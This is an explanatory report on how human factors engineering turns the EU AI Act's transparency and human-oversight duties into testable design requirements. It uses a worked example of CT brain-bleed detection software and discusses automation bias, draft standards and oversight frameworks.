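# Human factors requirements for transparency, user information and human oversight of AI systems

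## What the law requires and what human factors engineering does

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can follow what the system does, judge whether its output is right, and step in when it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI, requires this oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. It also requires the companies that provide those systems to explain them to the organisations that use them. Human factors engineers study what people can perceive, remember, decide and do under working conditions, then design equipment, tasks and workplaces to fit. They worked on cockpits and control rooms long before anyone applied their methods to machine learning.

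Human factors engineering is relevant to the Act because the Act's clauses assume that people can notice when a system starts to go wrong, read its output correctly, stay wary of it after months in which it was nearly always right, and know when to stop it. Whether people can do these things is an empirical question that a legal text cannot settle.

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital, an employer or a public agency. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to monitor the system and intervene when needed.

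### An illustrative case

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected brain bleeds on head CT scans, and a hospital runs 1,000 scans a month through it. The company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and a radiologist is the overseer. Of the 1,000 scans, 100 show a bleed. The software flags 90% of the scans that show a bleed (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 95% of those that do not (its specificity). These numbers are invented.

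| | Bleed present (100) | No bleed (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 correct alerts | 45 false alerts |
| Software does not flag it | 10 missed bleeds | 855 correct clearances |

The output is right on 945 scans and wrong on 55, and the screen doesn't show which are wrong. The radiologist has to catch as many of the errors as possible without overturning correct results. False alerts are easy to come across because they make up a third of all alerts (45 of 135), more than one a day on average. The errors that can kill a patient are the missed bleeds, which are scattered among the 865 unflagged scans, about one in every 87.

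### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The CT software falls under this route because it is itself a medical device, and diagnostic software of this kind normally needs a third-party assessment before sale.

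The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named within each area count. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software for recruitment and credit scoring as examples.

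Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider defines through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the draft guidelines, if a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion.

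According to the European Commission, having a human review a system's output does not affect whether the system's purpose falls on the Annex III list, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The law requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare material for an assessment, or improve work that a person has already completed. The human role can help to show that a system fits one of those descriptions, but a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring someone to review the output. No system that profiles people qualifies.

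That passage of the guidelines covers only Annex III. Neither of the product route's own two conditions mentions human involvement, so a radiologist's signature on every report would not seem to change the status of the CT software either.

As of early December 2026, the guidelines still appear to be a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable.

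### Articles 13, 14 and 26

Article 13 is about information, and it falls on the provider. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that deployers can understand. The instructions have to cover, among other things:

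- the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could lower it;
- foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and the kind of input data the system needs;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output;
- maintenance, software updates and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs.

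The information that Article 13 requires is for the deployer. The article does not give a patient in a scanner a right to an explanation, and it is separate from the Article 50 duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

Article 14 concerns oversight itself and also starts with the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the central demand: the design of a high-risk system, including its human-machine interface, must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some measures the provider builds in. Others it identifies in advance and leaves to the deployer to carry out. Either way they must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The article then names five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

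1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
2. stay aware of the tendency to rely on output automatically or too heavily, which the Act itself terms automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide in a given situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in the system's operation or halt it, through a stop button or something similar, so that it ends in a safe state.

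The Act sets no figure for "effectively", such as the share of the 55 wrong outputs that the radiologist should catch. The list's second item calls for awareness of automation bias, but a person may know about a bias and still show it. The list also omits the opposite problem, in which an overseer who has seen too many false alerts starts to dismiss correct ones.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use the system in line with its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the support they need. Deployers that control the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Deployers must also keep any logs they control for at least six months, and employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.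 Finally, deployers must monitor how the system performs. If radiologists had reason to think that the CT software had become dangerous even when staff followed the instructions, for example after a change of scanner, the hospital would have to suspend use and alert the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

Oversight depends on both the provider and the deployer. In radiology, the provider decides what appears on the radiologist's screen and how the stop function works, while the hospital, as deployer, decides how many scans the radiologist reads in a shift, how much time each one gets, and whether a junior doctor may overrule the software at night. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, so a provider can specify a sound oversight measure that still fails because the hospital has too few staff on shift.

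Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that retrained the CT software on its own scans might take on these obligations.

### When the duties start, and what changed in 2026

None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates shortly before the first. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including the CT software. The dates moved mainly because the technical standards meant to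 help providers show compliance were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the cut-off date, the European Parliament and Council allow it to keep selling identical units with no new obligations until it significantly changes the design. An older version of the CT software could therefore stay in use for years with whatever oversight controls it has now. The European Commission notes a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

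The Act's requirements for medical software may also be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give at least as much protection as the Act. In those areas, it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 26 is not included, so the hospital's duties would remain even if medical device law replaced some of the company's.

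The European Parliament and Council moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I of the AI Act to Section B. Most of the Act, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, does not apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, along with four other articles on matters such as quality management and incident reporting, but not Article 26. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* still groups machinery with medical devices in its list of deadlines. The date is the same for both, but the oversight duties for makers of AI-controlled machines will be in the Machinery Regulation.

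The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to every provider and deployer whatever the level of risk. It used to require them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them, taking into account those people's knowledge and experience and the setting. They need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The law firm Cooley describes the duty as shifting towards the Commission and member states, which must now support and facilitate these efforts. However, the enacted text adds that duty while keeping a weaker one on companies.

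The softer wording will matter less for overseers once Article 26 applies. A hospital that assigns a radiologist to oversee the CT software will then have to ensure that the radiologist has the necessary competence and training, which a general course on AI is unlikely to show. Until then, Article 4 is the only one of these clauses in force.

### What human factors engineering contributes

A human factors engineer reading Article 14 asks what the overseer has to do from minute to minute, and whether a person can do it with the information, time and controls available. The engineer breaks the work into tasks, designs screens and procedures around them, and watches real users try them. When several competent people make the same mistake, the engineer looks for the cause in the design before blaming the people. Several ideas from the field explain why oversight is so often harder than it sounds.

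Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A radiologist may perceive that the software has not flagged a scan without understanding that the provider never tested the software on patients with recent brain surgery. Article 14's demands that overseers understand a system's limits and interpret its output correctly largely concern the second part, understanding, whereas showing more facts on the screen helps only with perception.

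Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. This result is more relevant to someone who supervises a dashboard on which almost everything is normal than to someone who reads CT scans. Reading a scan is a far more active job than watching a dial, so the result does not apply to it directly.

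Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to their capacity. Too much leads people to skip checks, and an instruction to "review carefully" adds work without giving them more time to do it. Too little is also a problem, because people with nothing to do stop paying attention and need time to refocus.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error, both forms of over-reliance. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the radiologist in the CT example accepts one of the 45 false alerts. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, which could happen with any of the 10 bleeds the system missed. Under-reliance is the reverse, as when the radiologist dismisses one of the 90 correct alerts.

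*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on industrial process control and flight decks, brings these ideas together. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining work is mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. People can stay vigilant for only so long, which limits how well they can monitor. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades when the machine does the routine work, and the operator needs that skill at the worst moment, when something unusual has happened. If the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator also has no obvious standard by which to check it.

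The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and its setting differs from a radiology department in important ways. A radiologist who still reads every scan stays in practice, sees the same image that the software processed, and usually has minutes where a pilot may have seconds. The argument becomes stronger if radiologists stop reading unflagged scans closely, or if new trainees never learn to read without the software, because the hospital then becomes more like the plant that Bainbridge described.

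### In the loop and on the loop

How much these limits matter depends on the overseer's role. A person is in the loop if each output needs their approval before it takes effect, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while they monitor it and can intervene. In the hospital, a radiologist in the loop would confirm or reject the software's finding on every scan before it entered the patient's record. With a senior radiologist on the loop, the software would reorder the reading queue by itself, moving flagged scans to the front, while the radiologist watched the overall pattern and could switch the reordering off.

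Article 14 uses neither phrase, but the powers it lists cover both. The power to disregard or reverse an output suits a person who handles cases one at a time, and the power to halt the system suits a supervisor. The article requires approval of each case in only one field, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from features such as the face. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Data protection law has its own rules on decisions that no human takes part in.

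Being in the loop is probably the safer arrangement for a small number of important decisions. At 1,000 scans a month, however, it can become a habit of clicking "confirm", and the record will then show a human decision on every scan, including the 10 with a missed bleed. An on-the-loop supervisor avoids that repetitive work but may not look at those 10 scans in time. The supervisor is better placed to notice that the daily number of alerts has halved since the last software update, which a colleague approving scans one by one could easily miss.

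## Turning legal clauses into design requirements

Developers can't directly build or test a legal phrase such as "effectively overseen". Human factors engineers make it specific by asking what the overseer has to do because of the clause (the oversight task) and what that person must know, see or reach to do it (the user need). They then write down what the product will do to meet that need (the design requirement) and how well real users must perform with it (the acceptance criterion). The evidence is the test result, log or document that shows whether users met the criterion.

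### A requirement that nobody can fail

Under Article 14(4)(a) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, overseers must be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor its operation. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling this. A requirement such as "The user shall understand the limits of the system" would shift that duty to the user, such as a radiologist. The provider also could not fail this requirement, because it could always point to the page of the manual that lists the limits.

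A testable version starts from the task. Suppose the provider of the CT software never tested it on patients with recent brain surgery. The radiologist's task is to disregard its results on those scans. Radiologists need to learn of this limit while the scan is on the screen, since few people will recall a line from a manual in the middle of a night shift. The requirement could read: "If the patient's record shows brain surgery in the past 90 days, the software displays 'not tested on this kind of patient' instead of a result." For the criterion, the provider could show a mixed set of scans to radiologists who had no part in the design, ask of each scan whether the software was tested on such patients, and require 95% correct answers. If the radiologists score lower, the design has to change.

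The same clause covers monitoring, but the number of alerts limits what a provider can promise. The software raises 135 alerts a month, or about 4.5 a day. Nobody could meet a criterion that the radiologist must notice within a day if alerts have halved. If alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, about one ordinary day in six brings two or fewer, so a daily criterion would mostly produce false alarms. A weekly criterion is realistic, because the expected number over a week is about 31 and chance alone will halve it in far fewer than one week in a hundred.

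Article 14(2) helps with the harder question of where to set the number. Under it, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The criterion should therefore be based on the harm. The CT software misses 10 bleeds a month. If radiologists still find nine of them, one patient a month goes undiagnosed. If the absence of a flag reassures them so much that they find only seven, three patients do. If they skip the unflagged scans altogether, a misuse that any provider can foresee in a busy department, all ten patients go undiagnosed.

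### The five abilities, worked through

The table applies the same steps to each ability in Article 14(4). The thresholds are invented, like the other numbers in the example. A real provider would have to derive its thresholds from its own risk analysis.

| Clause | Oversight task | User need | Design requirement | Acceptance criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand limits and monitor | Ignore results on kinds of patient the provider never tested; notice a change in the alert rate | See the limit while reading the scan; see this week's alerts beside the usual number | The screen shows "not tested on this kind of patient" instead of a result; a weekly chart marks a halved alert rate | 95% correct answers about which scans the testing covered; supervisors report a simulated halving within a week | User test; replay of altered alert data |
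| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Judge every scan on the image, flagged or not | Know that "no flag" does not mean "no bleed" | An unflagged scan reads "no flag: about 1 in 87 of these has a bleed", never "clear" | Radiologists find at least 9 in 10 of the bleeds the software misses, and reject at most 1 in 20 of its correct alerts | Reading test with known errors mixed in |
| (c) Interpret the output | Decide how much weight a flag deserves | Know where the suspected bleed is and how often flags are wrong | Each flag outlines the suspect area and states "about 2 in 3 flags are correct" | 90% of radiologists, asked what a flag means, give a chance close to two in three | Comprehension test |
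| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Replace a wrong result with their own finding | Do it from the reading screen, without a senior's permission | One control changes the finding; the report and the queue update; the log keeps both versions | 95% of corrections succeed at the first attempt within 10 seconds; no old result stays in the patient's record | Usability test; test with the hospital's record system |
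| (e) Intervene or stop | Stop the software from reordering the queue | Find the control, and know what happens to waiting scans | A stop control on the queue screen; after a stop, the hospital's ordinary order returns and pending scans read "not analysed" | Every test user stops it within 30 seconds; no scan disappears in 100 simulated stops | Simulated failure; software log |

The criterion in row (b) measures radiologists' behaviour rather than their knowledge of bias. It counts correct alerts that they reject as well as wrong alerts that they accept, because a test of over-reliance alone would pass a radiologist who rejected every alert. Row (c) is included because someone who has heard that the software is "90% sensitive" may think a flag means a 90% chance of a bleed, when the true figure in this hospital is 67% (90 of 135 flags).

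Published attempts to turn legal clauses into design requirements differ most in the evidence they require. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) maps the Act's duties to verification activities. It divides these into controls, which check that a process or safeguard exists, and tests, which measure behaviour under set conditions. It lists several tests for robustness, such as stress testing and simulated attacks, but all seven of its activities for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that tamper-evident logs exist. A provider could therefore complete the oversight part without testing the system with users. The paper presents the mapping as a reference that is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

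Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, come closer to the last two columns of the table. Working with a bank's development and compliance teams, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for the makers of recruitment software. One question asks which "tests/drills/usability studies" demonstrate that overseers can detect anomalies and override or stop the system. Another asks for evidence that the measures against automation bias work, and a third asks which limits on delay and workload make timely intervention possible. All three fall under point 2(e) of Annex IV, which requires the provider's technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures. They ask for results but do not specify what results would be acceptable.

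### Built in, or left to the deployer

The "two in three" in row (c) holds only where 10% of scans show a bleed. In a hospital where 2% do, about 27% of the same software's flags would be correct. The provider can build the display, but the hospital has to supply the figure.

This division between built-in measures and measures left to the deployer comes from Article 14(3). The provider may use either kind or both, though the Act qualifies built-in measures with "when technically feasible". The provider has to identify the measures in both cases, so it can't sell the CT software with just a note that the hospital should arrange suitable oversight.

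Built-in measures work the same way in every hospital and at any hour. The provider can test them before sale, and they don't depend on whether a manager has read the instructions. For example, if the software doesn't display results for types of scan it was never tested on, radiologists can't over-rely on those results.

The case for deployer measures is that many causes of failed oversight lie outside the product. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists factors that psychologists associate with automation bias, including tiredness, training, accountability for the outcome, workload, task complexity, the social environment and interface design. The deployer controls most of these. Yet Article 14(4)(b), the only one of these duties that mentions automation bias, falls on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and authority" in Article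 26 should be read in light of Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet confirmed it.

Leaving a measure to the deployer also takes the provider little effort, but it can take the deployer a lot of staff time. If the instructions for the CT software say that a second radiologist should check every unflagged scan, 865 scans a month at five minutes each would take the hospital about 72 hours. The provider's risk analysis would then include a safeguard that few hospitals could staff. A provider that relies on such a measure should at least state how much staff time it takes and how much risk remains if the hospital leaves it out.

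As a working rule, the provider should build in whatever must work even when nobody is paying attention, and the hospital should decide what depends on people and time, such as who may press the stop control in row (e).

### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, are writing a standard on this subject, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft). If the European Commission accepts the final version and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. According to its abstract, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market.

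The public contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the edition from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives the draft's subjects but not its requirements. Oversight begins there with risk management, and the provider's work seems to start from risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe". Other headings cover overload, conflict and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. None of these terms appears in Article 14, but human factors engineers are familiar with all of them. For the CT software, the reaction time would presumably run from when the software fails to flag a bleed until treatment would be too late.

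The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In the hospital, staff could audit last month's unflagged scans, step in when an alert warns that the scanner's image quality has dropped, or have a senior radiologist watch the queue. The ten missed bleeds would trigger no alert, and next month's audit would find them too late to help the patients, so the hospital still needs someone to read the unflagged scans promptly.

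The list has headings on the conditions for using measures left to the deployer and on their "limitations on residual risk". The drafters therefore seem to have considered how much risk a provider may pass on to the deployer, but the headings don't specify a limit.

The list also has separate headings for disregard, override, reverse and the transition to a safe state. The Act puts the first three in one clause, but they can call for different controls. A radiologist disregards a flag by reading on as if it were not there, and overrides it by entering a different finding. Reversing an output is harder because it has already had an effect. For example, if the software has paged the stroke team, deleting the flag will not recall them. The draft's definitions may divide the terms differently.

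As of early December 2026, prEN 18229-3 still appears to be a draft. DIN published the English text on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, and no outcome is public. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) explains the exceptional fast track that the two bodies have adopted for AI standards. A standard can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. It is unclear whether this covers prEN 18229-3. If it does, weaknesses that commenters spotted this autumn could remain in the first edition. The quality management standard, EN 18286, has already reached the Official Journal. The Commission announced this on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

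A separate international document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105, 2025), also still appears to be a draft. It entered the ballot stage on 24 November 2025, and the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. It is for organisations of all types and extends an earlier specification on the controllability of AI systems. It may help providers think through their designs, but an international standard doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity with EU law.

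### The Spanish guide

Providers can already use the non-binding oversight guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025). The agency developed it with participants in the country's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out compliance under supervision. The guide goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, using an insulin pump and a system for granting social aid as examples.

The guide's most concrete advice is on automation bias. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether people catch them. For example, the insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to spot the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it only for testing and training, because the agency fears that it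 could cause a real error in live work. The test results would supply the evidence for row (b) of the table, although the guide doesn't say how many errors a doctor has to catch.

The agency usually recommends that a person approve each action in high-risk uses, even at high volumes, and advises against systems that act first and let a person reverse the action later. The log should record both what the system proposed and what the person did. The advice on volume is doubtful because approval easily becomes a habit, and the agency concedes in its guide that approving every action is often impossible when there are many.

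For Article 14(4)(a), on understanding the system's limits, the guide's only measure is to follow the agency's transparency guide. For 14(4)(c), on interpreting the output, it refers to the same transparency guide but also names three techniques: moving from the general to the particular, adapting the language to the reader, and showing what would have changed the result. The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that a provider or deployer might produce. Of these, 24 cover how the system meets other articles of the Act, such as those on data or cybersecurity, so a company could write all 24 without learning whether a doctor would notice a wrong dose.

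According to the guide, oversight needs "human presence at some point in the process". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper that models oversight and penalties mathematically, interprets Article 14 more strictly, as requiring a person who is able to override, so presence alone is not enough. This interpretation is closer to the text of the Act, and the guide's advice on reversing and deactivating the system fits it better than the guide's opening statement does. The guide also refers readers to part 1 of the draft European standard for human oversight, but CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft of that part covers only logging.

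### Is awareness of bias enough?

Article 14(4)(b) requires awareness of automation bias, not resistance to it, but some readers in industry already assume it requires more. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German engineering association, lists "prevention of automation bias" among what oversight must ensure. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of the opposite mistake, in which providers treat the clause as merely a duty to notify. The provider of the CT software would then do no more than show a line such as "Beware of over-reliance" at login.

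Laux and Ruschemeier read the clause together with Article 14(1), which requires that people can oversee the system effectively. On this reading, a provider has to check whether its awareness measures work, and repeated automation bias among overseers could count as evidence that they don't. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which the provider only has to enable awareness and is not responsible for what the radiologist actually thinks. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because it would make the word "effectively" meaningless. Their argument is persuasive, but it remains an interpretation until the Court of Justice rules on it.

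Even if they are right, the duty is hard to enforce. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed that the software also missed might have overlooked it anyway, so one case proves little. With ten such scans a month, it would take many months to distinguish a department that finds nine in ten of the bleeds from one that finds eight. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts would have to rely on experts, who could look at the warnings staff received or check the time stamps for decisions made too fast.

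Enforcement is harder still where people disagree about the right answer. A later scan will usually show whether a patient had a bleed, but the fairness of a hiring decision can remain in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring system defines a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The overseer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. Nobody can then say with confidence that an overseer who accepted the output was biased.

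Because the clause leaves out under-reliance, a provider could satisfy it by making people so suspicious that they reject good results, which could harm patients whose bleeds the software had found. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have preferred such errors because they leave the decision with a human. They want harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias. They also regard testing each oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system. The contents list of prEN 18229-3 includes "Testing for automation bias" and "Awareness of automation bias", but both headings and the start of the next topic are on the same page, which leaves little room for a detailed method.

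### Who sets the threshold?

In *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, written as the Act neared adoption, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) objected more broadly that it left many of its terms without enough detail. For example, providers must give information about accuracy and limitations, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed it must be or which methods they may use. The word "effectively" in Article 14 is open to the same objection. Calero Valdez and colleagues acknowledge that the drafters deliberately chose abstract wording to keep the law flexible and close loopholes. But they fear a repeat of cookie banners, which met the letter of EU data protection law but were ignored by almost everybody.

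The usual reply is that product safety law works this way on purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) notes in its introduction that the Act belongs to this system, in which the law sets the aim, standards describe how to reach it, and the manufacturer's risk management deals with the particular product. A single figure in the Act would not suit every product. The share of errors that an overseer must catch should differ between a system that detects bleeds, where a miss can kill a patient within hours, and one that scores exams, where a student can appeal against a wrong score.

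That explains why the Act contains no number, but it does not show that anyone else will supply one. Because prEN 18229-3 applies to all sectors, it can hardly state how many missed bleeds a radiologist should find. The companion standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft in May. The research is also limited. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes an oversight framework, the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood", so the committees have no established figure to adopt.

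Outsiders also have difficulty following the work. Ongoing standards projects are confidential, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

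The reply is also stronger for some systems than for others. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that product safety law assumes one can measure harm and compare it with an acceptable level. That assumption suits the CT software but suits recruitment software much less, because a violated right is not a quantity that a provider can trade off against convenience.

In practice the provider will therefore have to choose most thresholds itself, although it has a commercial interest in lenient ones. Calero Valdez and colleagues point out that qualities such as usability emerge only when particular people use a product for particular goals. The provider therefore cannot derive its thresholds from the software's specification. For the CT software, it would have to measure how many bleeds radiologists find without the tool, decide how far that number may fall on the scans the tool gets wrong, and record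 its reasons before the user test begins, so that an assessor can challenge them.

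## Deciding what the overseer must do and whether a person can do it

Before a provider can hold radiologists to a threshold, it has to know what it is asking them to do and whether anyone could do it. Human factors engineers use task analysis to find this out. They take a goal, such as treating every patient with a bleed in time, and break it into steps small enough to observe. For each step, they record who must notice what, what information reveals it and how much time there is. They also decide which steps to give to people and which to the machine, a process called allocation of functions.

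Engineers long made that decision by comparing the strengths of people and machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people did better, such as recognising patterns and improvising, and what machines did better, such as routine repetition. The list is partly out of date, since software now recognises patterns in brain scans. It also doesn't account for Bainbridge's point that a person left with only the remaining tasks may lack the practice to do them. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens instead asked how far to automate each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The CT software analyses every scan and may act by moving flagged scans up the queue,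 but it leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist.

A first analysis for the hospital might look like this, with invented time limits.

| What someone must notice | Who | From what information | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software flagged a scan with no bleed | Radiologist reading the scan | The image and the outlined area | Minutes, before the stroke team acts on the flag |
| The software missed a bleed | Radiologist reading the scan | The image only | Within an hour of the scan |
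| The software has stopped analysing scans | Whoever runs the reading queue | "Not analysed" beside each new scan | Minutes |
| The software misses more bleeds since a scanner change | Clinical safety officer | Audits and later diagnoses | Weeks |
| Staff use the software on children, whom its intended purpose excludes | Compliance officer | Usage logs and the instructions for use | Days |

### The Dagstuhl framework

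The time limits run from minutes to weeks, so one overseer can hardly cover everything in the table. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer, Tim Miller and colleagues, divides oversight into layers along similar lines. One of its examples is a tool that detects bleeds on head CT scans. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

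Real-time oversight means watching individual outputs and correcting or stopping them before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects a wrong report. Systemic oversight usually means monitoring totals and trends over days or weeks. A safety officer who sees the software's performance drift can have it retrained or change how staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for example when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. One person can fill more than one role. In a single shift, a radiologist can use the software, correct its output and report a worrying pattern to the safety officer.

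Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding goals. The first is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the CT software crashes, the hospital needs radiologists who can manage the full queue unaided. The second is error detection, which means finding wrong outputs and deciding whether to override them. The third is synergy, which means overriding the wrong outputs while leaving the right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone. Article 14 lists powers that suit handover and error detection, but it doesn't require synergy. A provider should state which goal it is promising, because the evidence that people can achieve each one differs considerably.

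The framework also lists preconditions for oversight. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the skill and authority to act, and a workable intervention has to exist. For a missed bleed, detection is the precondition most likely to fail, since the image is on the screen, radiologists know what a bleed looks like, and they can enter a different finding.

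Nobody has yet shown that using the framework reduces harm. Its developers tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that filling it in exposed problems they might otherwise have overlooked. In the hiring case, for example, two people were both formally responsible for oversight, and each might have left it to the other.

### Aviation's classes of AI

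In a conference paper, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI systems into levels by the role that remains for the human user. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, splits the upper levels further.

| Level | What the AI does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with it |
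| 1A and 1B | Supports the user's perception and analysis (1A) or choice of action (1B) | Takes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A and 2B | Can choose and carry out actions in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with the user | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors from a distance as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

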